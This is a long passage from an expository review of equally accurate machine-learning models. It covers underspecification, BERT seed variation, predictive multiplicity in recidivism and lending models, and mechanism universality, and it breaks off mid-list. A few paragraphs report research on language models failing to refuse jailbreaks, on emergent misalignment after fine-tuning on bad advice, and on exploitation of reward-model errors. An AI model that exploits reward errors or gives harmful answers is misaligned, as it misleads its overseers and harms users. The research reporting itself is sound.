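Noise alone doesn't ensure that a small tree will match a forest. On the noisy waveform data, where no method can get below an error of 14%, the forest's error was 17.2% and the CART tree's was 29.1%. A better tree or another kind of simple model might close the gap. *Amazing Things* notes that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different samples.

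The article limits its argument to noisy tabular data. When a complicated rule determines the outcome exactly, the Rashomon set can be very small and may contain no simple models. The article accepts that specialized neural networks have a clear advantage for images and text. Easy problems such as recognizing handwritten digits are exceptions because the categories are so distinct that almost any method does well.

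The same reasoning applies to imitating a complex model with a simple one. The complex model's outputs contain no noise, so the simple model has to reproduce a complicated rule exactly. Breiman's money manager, who showed clients trees fitted to neural networks, faced this problem. A tree fitted directly to the noisy stock returns might have lost less accuracy.

Breiman was therefore wrong to treat the conflict between accuracy and simplicity as a general rule, though it is real for images and language. For tabular data, the FICO result is a good reason to try simple models first. Complex models may still be slightly more accurate, and whether a lender should ignore a difference of one percentage point is a judgment about how much lost accuracy is acceptable.

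### How tolerance and class affect the answer

The size of a Rashomon set can be extremely sensitive to the tolerance, θ. In ridge regression with p inputs, the set is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to θ^(p/2). Doubling the tolerance doubles the volume with two inputs but multiplies it by 1,024 with 20. When Semenova and colleagues tried other tolerances for trees, the ratios changed but kept the same general pattern as depth increased. Comparisons between model classes may therefore be more dependable than any single ratio.

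The effect of noise also depends on whether the tolerance θ is a fixed amount or a percentage of the lowest loss. The ellipsoid's size depends on the inputs, the penalty and θ, but not on the outcomes, so noisier outcomes don't enlarge it if θ is fixed. In the earlier example with two correlated inputs, the loss was 1 + 0.1(a − 1)², and a tolerance of 0.1 allowed a to run from 0 to 2. If the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 4, the same fixed tolerance gives the same range, but a tolerance of 10% grows to 0.4 and widens the range to −1 to 3. For squared error, a finding that noisier outcomes have more good models may therefore simply reflect the use of a percentage.

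The choice of loss can also change the result. In one example in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, the tree with the best score had no splits, so it put every case in the same category. Weighting errors in the two categories equally made a tree with six leaves the best.

The pattern ratio is uninformative for a very flexible model class. If a class can produce every possible list of predictions, the number of good patterns is the number of ways to make no more mistakes than the tolerance allows. With 100 cases, two categories and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, about 79 million of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns are good. The ratio is about 6 × 10⁻²³ for every such data set, whether the labels follow a simple rule or are pure noise.

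Restricting the model class can predetermine the conclusion. In the PRAXIS comparison, λ was 0.02 per end point, so a tree with five extra end points had to reduce the error by 10 percentage points to keep the same score. A Rashomon set defined this way will consist mostly of small trees even if larger ones predict better. To learn whether small trees are accurate enough, an analyst has to compare their test error with that of models outside the class, as the FICO table does.

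## Underspecification and behavior outside the test set, from 2019

The researchers who computed Rashomon sets wanted to use good models to learn about the data. From 2019, researchers who trained neural networks for practical tasks asked instead whether networks that score equally well on test data also behave alike on inputs that the test data don't cover.

### One hundred runs of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. To use it for a particular task, developers usually add a small output layer to the pretrained network and fine-tune the whole network, which means training it further on examples of the task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights on the same examples, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

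The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On 9,815 held-out pairs of sentences from MNLI, a standard collection, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 models labeled the same 6,526 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

A model can do fairly well on such pairs by assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a collection designed to expose this and two similar shortcuts. The table covers five types of pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would score 50%, and always using the shortcut would score 0%.

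| Type of pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot, so the pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse beside the pilot saw the cook, so the cook saw the pilot | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The nurse called the pilot who the cook saw, so the pilot called the cook | 9% | 33% | 67% |
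| Conjunction | The nurse saw the pilot and the cook, so the pilot saw the cook | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The nurse was helped by the pilot, so the nurse helped the pilot | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The ranges in the first four rows are far too wide to be due to chance, which would typically move a model's accuracy by about 5 points even if each type had only 100 pairs. The averages are all below 50%, so a typical run relied on the shortcut, but some runs relied on it much less than others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs that avoided the shortcut and those that relied on it in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

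McCoy and colleagues think that the loss has many minima, none of which training favors, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. They guessed that the models would have varied even more if they had also repeated BERT's pretraining.

### Underspecification and ordinary shift

The term "underspecification" comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a study led by researchers at Google. A pipeline, their word for the whole procedure that turns data into a model, is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere. For example, if two inputs are always equal in the training domain, linear models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) make the same predictions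 there, but their predictions differ once the inputs take different values.

Cox had warned in 2001 that predictions become tentative when conditions change, and machine learning researchers already knew one reason for this. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a model that recognizes the machine will be more accurate on held-out images from that hospital. The most accurate models will therefore all use this clue, and they will all do badly at a hospital that uses its machines differently. D'Amour and colleagues describe this failure as a structural mismatch between training and use.

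Underspecification is a separate problem. It would arise if a model that ignored the machine scored just as well on the held-out images, so that nothing in the procedure favored either model. An extra requirement can then pick out a better model without lowering test accuracy, whereas a structural mismatch forces the developer to change the data or accept a lower test score.

Retraining with different random choices helps distinguish the two. If the runs tie on the test data and only some of them fail elsewhere, a model can do equally well on the test data without that failure. The BERT models fit this pattern on swapped subjects and objects, where their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, but not on passives, where it never exceeded 4%. A failure that all runs share could still be avoidable, because the training procedure may lead every run to the same one of several equally accurate solutions.

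### The epidemic example

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a model that has only two unknown parameters. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch a disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days that an infection lasts. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference but say little about β and D separately. The height of the epidemic depends on their product, βD, which is the number of people that each early case infects:

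largest share infected at once = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

The three settings below all have an early growth rate of 0.1 per day, so infections at first double about every seven days.

| D (days) | β (per day) | βD | Largest share infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3 | 30% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to the early part of an epidemic, the result depended on the starting value of D. Runs that matched the early data equally well forecast very different epidemics. A health agency could choose between them using evidence other than case counts, such as records of how long patients stay infectious.

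*Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues as evidence that the limits of fitting algorithms can lead different runs to different good models, even when a single best model exists. This applies to their experiments with random seeds but not to their epidemic example, where the early data barely distinguish the candidate models and a better fitting algorithm would not help.

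### Stress tests on images, patients and language

For practical systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of each model, usually changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They checked that the versions scored equally well on ordinary test data, then compared them on stress tests, which measure qualities that matter in use but are left out of the ordinary test score. Some stress tests compare accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a changed source, such as a new camera. A third kind changes a detail that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun, and checks whether the prediction changes.

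The image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, each trained from a different random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was practically the same. On some tests with photographs degraded by pixelation, blur or changes in contrast, accuracy varied between seeds by "orders of magnitude more", according to D'Amour and Heller (2021) in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. The spread on ordinary photographs was tiny, so a spread many times as large could still be small. If the original spread were 0.1 percentage points, for example, one ten times as large would be one point.

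A network that handled one kind of damage well was not reliably good at the others, so the developer could not just keep one "robust" copy. A much larger pretraining set did not solve the problem. D'Amour and Heller report a similar pattern for a network pretrained on 300 million images, even though only the fine-tuning seed varied.

The two medical imaging systems were research prototypes. One looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its performance varied more between seeds on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The other recognized skin conditions. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied.

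Both systems had been tested only on randomly held-out data. Medical reporting guidelines already include validation on data from elsewhere, and regulators ask for further checks before a device reaches patients. The experiments support those requirements, but they don't show that approved devices have the same fault.

Scores for small groups of patients also call for some caution, because a score based on few cases varies between runs by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) gives a way to separate this noise from real differences. It describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, trained to recognize paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. On an unlimited test set, the estimated figures would be 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore account for about 7% of the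 variance (the square of the standard deviation) for the smaller model and about 86% for the larger.

D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. It can rely on the patient's physiology or on signs of hospital routine, such as the time of day attached to a record. The seed affected how much the model relied on each. A model that depends on hospital routine may fail when the routine changes, even if the patients stay the same.

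In the language experiments, the seed affected how strongly models built on BERT relied on associations between gender and occupation. The study also found that equally good genetic risk scores differed in how well they carried over to other populations.

Like the pools of networks that Apicella and colleagues trained, these experiments probably understate how much equally accurate models can differ.

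### What this adds to the Rashomon effect

D'Amour (2021) wrote *Revisiting Rashomon*, a comment on Breiman's article, for the article's twentieth anniversary. The comment treats underspecification as the Rashomon effect under another name and describes the 2020 study as a large-scale investigation of it. D'Amour noticed only after finishing the study that Breiman had run a small version of the same experiment by training one network 100 times.

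Breiman's version of the problem did not include a stress test. He worried about people who draw conclusions about the data from a single model. D'Amour points out that the problem also affects people who have no interest in interpreting the model. A bank that only wants to automate credit decisions still needs a model that tolerates errors in the data and is insensitive to characteristics such as race. Choosing a model for its test accuracy does not directly ensure either property.

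D'Amour also argues against expecting the problem to fade as models become more accurate. A model that reproduces nature's outputs very closely may not reproduce its inner workings. The gains in vision and language came from ever more flexible classes of model, which have more ways to reach the same accuracy. Image classifiers, for example, often use textures or patterns that people can't see or would consider secondary.

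This argument is sound, and it is compatible with a result about Rashomon sets. Semenova and colleagues proved that good models can disagree less when the lowest error is small, but their limit applies only to disagreement on the cases used to measure the error. An error of 1% on ordinary photographs does not limit how a model behaves on pixelated ones.

### Seeds in larger language models

BERT is small by current standards, and the problem might not affect later, larger models. The evidence is limited because pretraining a large model repeatedly is expensive, so researchers have mostly repeated pretraining for small models or repeated only the cheaper fine-tuning stage.

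Average abilities look fairly stable across seeds. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went similarly across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated its most important comparison with three seeds at 3 billion parameters, and the effect of the training method it studied kept its direction and size. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three seeds gave similar results on most tests of grammar. The tests with larger gaps tended to have relatively low accuracy.

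Larger language models seem to vary less with the random seed used in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained from different seeds differed in their next-word probabilities. The differences shrank early in training and then grew. Late in training they shrank again, but only in the larger models. The models differed more on rare words than on common ones, and more on content words than on function words such as "the". An average over all words can therefore hide differences on the rarer ones.

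In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, but someone who trained only one network at each size might see a sudden jump in ability.

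They looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced the weights in its last layers with random ones 80 times, each time continuing training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. At 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored around 25% or higher.

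The addition result is relevant to underspecification in much the same way as the BERT study, because it concerns numbers longer than any in training. The Qwen2.5 runs, by contrast, had different scores on the benchmark itself, so any developer who measured the score would see the failure.

Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on a benchmark of about 1,000 questions and found that a different seed shifted the score by about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. Runs with such different scores are not equally accurate, but a developer who trains each recipe once could mistake a lucky seed for a better recipe. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured human-like cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores on a broad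 knowledge exam varied only mildly less than the biases did.

Later studies support the guess that repeated pretraining would matter more than repeated fine-tuning. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined 25 reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that which unsafe requests a model fails to refuse depends more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

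Some unwanted behaviors do not depend on luck. After fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field, a language model may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time, to look for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested on more questions, and they found no such run that behaved meaningfully better. They varied the schedule on only one model and one set of advice, and a better-behaved solution may exist that none of their schedules reached.

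Larger models appear to vary less from run to run on average, but their untested behavior still differs. Few of these studies pretrained a model above 1 billion parameters more than once, so they give little direct evidence about the largest models.

### Choosing among tied models

The most direct remedy is to state what a model must do besides predict well, and to test for it. D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers specify stress tests for any system meant for real use. Once a requirement is quantified, developers can also train for it, for example by adding pixelated copies of the training photographs. McCoy and colleagues suggest training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, or networks designed to favor the right kind of solution.

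Knowledge of the subject can also supply constraints. A measured value of D would remove most of the ambiguity in the epidemic forecasts, and a doctor might insist that a model of kidney injury ignore the time of day. The value of such constraints depends on how accurate that knowledge is. If the time of day did carry medical information, excluding it would make the model worse.

Breiman suggested averaging the competing models. D'Amour agrees that this brings stability and often better accuracy, but compares it to averaging contradictory causal theories, which rarely gives the right answer. In the 2020 study, averaged models often did better on stress tests, but where the individual models varied a lot, the average could do worse than the best of them.

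The BERT results show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On pairs with swapped subjects and objects, the 100 models were right 19% of the time on average, and the best model scored 66%. A majority vote is right about a pair only when at least half of the models are. That can be true of at most 38% of the pairs, because if half of the models were right on 38% of the pairs, the average would already be 19%.

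A developer can instead train many models and keep the one that does best on the stress tests. Because the models tie on ordinary test data, this does not lower accuracy there. Choosing by the ordinary score would not have the same effect. In the paraphrase experiment, the 15% of smaller BERT models with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. A stress test score can also be partly luck, so the developer should check the chosen model on fresh stress data.

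All these remedies except averaging require someone to know in advance what might go wrong. D'Amour and Heller accept that stress testing has to be repeated, since both the requirements and the world keep changing. Repeating the tests only partly solves the problem, because a new test often follows a failure that has already harmed someone. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass the next. The BERT model with the best score on swapped subjects and objects was still wrong about at least 96% of the passives.

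Comparing varied models can give some warning of errors without a specific test for them. If several models that tie on the test data disagree about a new input, the data did not determine the answer, and the system can pass the case to a person. This method fails when the models make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. Comparing the BERT models would likewise have given few warnings about passives, since nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

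## Equally accurate models that decide differently about a person, from 2020

Two models with the same error rate can be wrong about different people, even when everyone they judge resembles the training cases. If the models decide who gets a loan or parole, the choice between them changes the outcome for some of those people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun called this disagreement predictive multiplicity and proposed two measures of it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), which they presented at a conference in 2020.

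### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Both measures compare the models in a Rashomon set with a baseline, the model that the developer would otherwise use. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set reverses the baseline's prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with another model from the set.

Suppose four models predict which of ten defendants will be rearrested, and each model is wrong about two defendants. Each prediction is either yes or no, so two models disagree about a defendant exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

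| Model | Wrong about | Disagrees with the baseline about |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 and 2 | – |
| A | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 5 | 2 and 5 |

Switching to model B changes four of the ten predictions, more than switching to A or C, so the discrepancy is 40%. Five of the ten people would get a different prediction from at least one of the three alternatives, so the ambiguity is 50%.

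Every disagreement is a mistake by one of the two models, which limits the discrepancy:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline's error) + tolerance

In the example, the limit is 2 × 20% + 0, or 40%, and model B reaches it. Ambiguity has no such limit. If the model class allows every possible list of predictions, a developer can reverse any one person's prediction while adding at most one mistake, so ambiguity is 100% whenever the tolerance permits one extra mistake. Ambiguity is informative only for a restricted class, such as linear models.

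### Predictions of rearrest in the United States

Marx and colleagues computed both measures for linear models on eight data sets about US defendants and prisoners. For each person, their program looked for the most accurate linear model that reversed the baseline's prediction for that person. The person counted toward ambiguity if this model's error was within one percentage point of the baseline's.

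On the COMPAS data about rearrest for any crime, the baseline's error rate was about 33%, the ambiguity was 44%, and the discrepancy was 17%. The formula's upper limit on discrepancy was 66%, so the good models agreed far more than the limit required. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For one person whom the COMPAS baseline predicted would be rearrested, the program found a model that predicted the opposite and had the same training and test error, to a tenth of a percentage point.

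Marx and colleagues would have missed most of this with a less thorough search. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%.

Ambiguity can affect some racial and ethnic groups more than others. On the COMPAS data about violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which measures ambiguity in predicted probabilities, reports a different pattern for rearrest: 98% for Hispanics, 49% for Caucasians and 39% for African-Americans. The most affected group seems to depend on the data and the measure.

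### Rashomon capacity

A cut-off can exaggerate disagreement between models. If one model gives a defendant a 49% chance of rearrest and another gives 51%, a 50% cut-off turns almost identical scores into opposite predictions. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) therefore measures how much the good models' scores for one person vary.

Their measure finds the score that best represents all the models' scores for that person, then averages how far the models' scores lie from it. It weights the models to make this average as large as possible, so a few models that disagree still affect the result when most agree. The result is 1 if every good model gives the same score, and it equals the number of categories if, for each category, some good model gives the person a probability of 1 of belonging to it.

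With two categories, scores of 49% and 51% give a capacity of almost exactly 1, and scores of 10% and 90% give about 1.44. Scores of 40% and 60% give only 1.02, although many people would consider a 20-point gap large. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small when scores vary a lot, and they recommend reporting disagreement in both scores and decisions.

Hsu and Calmon also proved that, for each person, a few models (at most one per category) capture the whole spread of scores. For a yes-or-no prediction, the models with the highest and lowest scores are enough. They look for these models by adjusting a trained network's weights to push one person's score up or down until the loss exceeds the tolerance. This revealed more disagreement than training 100 networks from different starting weights.

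### Chance and fairness

Predictions also depend on which people happened to be in the training data. To measure this, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, fitted 101 models to different bootstrap samples. They then calculated each person's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, picked at random, give that person the same answer:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1))

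B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict each outcome. If all 101 models agree, the self-consistency is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is 0.495, and the person's prediction is effectively a coin toss. Ambiguity would count the person the same way whether one model differs from the rest or the models split evenly. However, the 101 models need not be equally accurate, so self-consistency in this study measures instability in Breiman's sense, not disagreement within a Rashomon set.

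With random forests on the COMPAS data, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter.

This matters for research on fairness, where researchers often compare error rates between groups using only a few models. Cooper and colleagues found that these error rates varied radically between models, and that on most data sets the gaps between groups nearly disappeared on average. Among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, for example, logistic regressions wrongly flagged an average of 14.7% of nonwhite defendants and 12.6% of white ones. The results held on mortgage data with hundreds of thousands of cases, but two of the tasks they tried were exceptions.

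The study gives strong reason to distrust claims of bias, or of a cure for bias, that rest on a handful of models. It doesn't show that a system in use is fair, because a court uses one model, whose gap may be much larger than the average. Calculating error rates also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, but arrest records may reflect unequal policing.

### Prison releases in Catalonia

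Prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to help staff assess an inmate's risk of reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. Each record had 43 inputs, such as level of education and age at first crime. The models predicted whether the person would commit a crime within five years of release and return to prison to serve a sentence for it, so a rearrest alone did not count.

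Singh and Castillo built scoring systems with whole-number weights, in which a worse record could never lower the predicted risk. They searched for systems whose training error was within one percentage point of the best they had found and whose error rates differed little by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 such models and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

The average self-consistency was 91%. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and most of the remaining people had scores close to the cut-off. The models agreed this often even though their weights differed considerably.

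They compared the result with the lowest mathematically possible agreement, which occurs when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the people. In the ten-person example, two randomly chosen models agree on about 70% of the people on average. If the eight mistakes had fallen on eight different people, that figure would be 60%. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error of a typical scoring system in this study, the minimum is about 54%.

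Singh and Castillo conclude that having many good models need not make decisions severely arbitrary. That is a fair reading of the 91%, but at least one model disagreed with the others about roughly 30% of the people, or about 560. This share is the ambiguity within the 78 models, and it is well within the range Marx and colleagues found. On average, the models agreed on these disputed cases as much as they would if they had split 64 to 14.

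The true ambiguity may be higher, because the 78 models are only the ones the search found. On the COMPAS data, a similar shortcut found less than a quarter of the ambiguity. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they didn't test whether some other acceptable model could reverse a given person's prediction. All 78 models were also trained on the same data, so the 91% doesn't include the variation that Cooper and colleagues measured. The results therefore differ from those on COMPAS partly because the methods differ.

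### Can accuracy justify a decision?

Lenders have traditionally defended a model by pointing to its accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that this defense assumes there is only one most accurate model. If an equally accurate model would have led to approval for a rejected applicant, accuracy doesn't explain why the lender used the model it did. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three US credit bureaus. If the bureaus had similar information and aims, much of that difference probably came from predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person.

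Some legal scholars are less troubled. Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have one particular model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness is a problem only when it shuts a person out everywhere, for example because all lenders use the same algorithm. On this view, disagreement between models is useful because an applicant rejected by one lender can try another.

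Creel and Hellman's argument works better for loans than for prisons, because an inmate can't apply to a different parole authority. Kim's argument has some force in both settings. A person has only a weak complaint if some good model would have decided differently, since a flexible enough class contains such a model for almost anybody. The complaint is much stronger if half of the good models would have, and self-consistency measures that better than ambiguity does.

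### The search for a less discriminatory model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas also see an opportunity, because if many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose one that treats groups more equally without giving up accuracy.

This has consequences under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A court first asks whether the practice has such an effect, then whether the firm has a legitimate business reason for the practice. A firm with such a reason can still lose if the plaintiff identifies an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity.

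Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that the firm should have to search for such alternatives before it uses a model. The firm has the data and already compares many models during development, while the plaintiff usually has neither the data nor the expertise. They also argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. This duty has some precedent in the early 1970s, when several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. But a 1975 Supreme Court decision described it as the plaintiff's task to show that one did, and Congress wrote that approach into employment law in 1991. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a range of federal and state regulators had by then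 told firms to search.

An independent monitor ran one such search for the online lender Upstart after finding that its model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. The monitor tried different subsets of the inputs and different training settings. Black, Koepke and colleagues report that, in this limited search, the monitor found models with less disparity and comparable performance.

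The error rate limits how far a search can reduce the disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women and makes four mistakes in total. Another model with four mistakes can differ on at most eight people, so it can't reduce the gap of 20 percentage points below 12. With 60 mistakes, the same calculation sets no useful limit. The claim that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy also depends on the tolerance. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, a tolerance of one percentage point allows 1,000 extra mistakes.

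A more serious difficulty is that a gap measured on one set of people may not hold for another. Before Singh and Castillo searched for fairer models, their scoring systems' false alarm rates differed between groups by an average of 30 percentage points on the training data, but only 2.5 points on the 2019 releases. Cooper and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. As with stress tests, the developer should check the chosen model on fresh data.

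A developer who wants to keep a disparity can also use the freedom to choose among models. Black, Raghavan and Barocas warn that a developer may be able to remove a controversial input, such as race, and still get the same predictions from other inputs. They therefore recommend stating requirements for the predictions themselves.

### Averaging, abstaining and giving the benefit of the doubt

Extra requirements rarely narrow the choice to one model. Marx and colleagues chose among good COMPAS models by how equal their accuracy was across racial groups, and 102 were within one percentage point of the best on that criterion. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

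A developer can combine the remaining models by majority vote, as in bagging. This removes most of the dependence on chance, but if 60% of the models would flag a defendant, the combined result doesn't show that 40% would not. When the models split evenly on a person, the result still depends on chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that bagging alone can't overcome arbitrariness.

Voting can also make rejection more uniform. If 60% of good models would reject an applicant, three lenders that each pick a good model at random will all reject that applicant about 22% of the time. If all three use the same majority vote, they will all reject the applicant every time. Black, Raghavan and Barocas therefore suggest that a central authority such as a government use voting, and that competing firms choose a model at random.

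Cooper and colleagues prefer that a system abstain when self-consistency is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers only if at least 87 of 101 models agree. On census income data, the error was 8% for the people it answered about and close to 40% for the rest, compared with 17% for an ordinary forest. On COMPAS, forests would have abstained on almost half of the people. Bagging each model first reduces abstentions but raises the error on the cases that remain. Abstaining is more candid than voting, but someone still has to decide the hard cases, and may do so just as arbitrarily. An applicant who gets no loan in the meantime has in effect been refused.

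Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, because they hold that doubt should favor the accused. Compared with a typical single scoring system, this reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of those who did not reoffend, or about 200 people. It raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%, or about 77 people, though RisCanvi missed 84%. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on views about punishment and public safety, not on accuracy. The policy's results also depend on how hard the developer searches for models, because adding a model to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it. An authority that adopted the policy would have to specify in advance which models count.

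## Whether networks trained on one task learn the same mechanism, 2015 to 2026

Equally accurate models can give different answers about the same person. Even two networks that agree on every input may compute their answers differently. This matters to researchers who study how networks work internally, because if every network trained on a task learned the same mechanism, explaining one would explain the rest. The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks develop similar internals.

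### Putting the units in the same order

Two networks with different weights can still share a mechanism, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not the function it computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports that the image classifier ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ equivalent orderings. The paper examines how much of the difference between two separately trained networks disappears once their units are in matching order.

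Their test was to average the two networks' weights. Suppose a network has two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, so that it returns its input unchanged. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and the outgoing weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes the same function. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If we swap the units back before averaging, the average is the original network.

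Ainsworth and colleagues measured the loss at every point on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

barrier = (highest loss on the line) − (average loss of the two networks)

Their fastest method takes seconds and goes through the layers repeatedly, pairing units with similar weights. After this matching, the barrier fell to zero for networks that recognize handwritten digits and for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but thin networks still had a barrier. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%.

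Much of the apparent difference between the wide networks therefore came from the order of their units. A zero barrier shows only that blends of two networks also have a low average loss, so the networks may still use different mechanisms. Two networks may also share a mechanism even if a barrier remains, because nobody can try all the orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed good solutions that no reordering could connect, so the similarity they found must come partly from the usual training methods, which seem to favor one kind of solution.

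### The clock and the pizza

The most closely studied case is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. There are only 3,481 (59 × 59) possible inputs, so a network can get all of them right.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, at angle A for the first number and B for the second, and stores each position as a cosine and a sine. It then adds the angles with the identities

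cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally, it scores each candidate answer, at angle C, by cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C equals A + B. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of 1.

The identities require the network to multiply values that depend on the two inputs. Transformers, the type of network used here, can do this through attention, a step that mixes information from different inputs in proportions that themselves depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with fixed proportions, which takes away this way of multiplying. It still learned the task, by a method they call the pizza algorithm:

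1. Place both numbers on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them. It lies inside the circle, on a line through the center at angle (A + B)/2.
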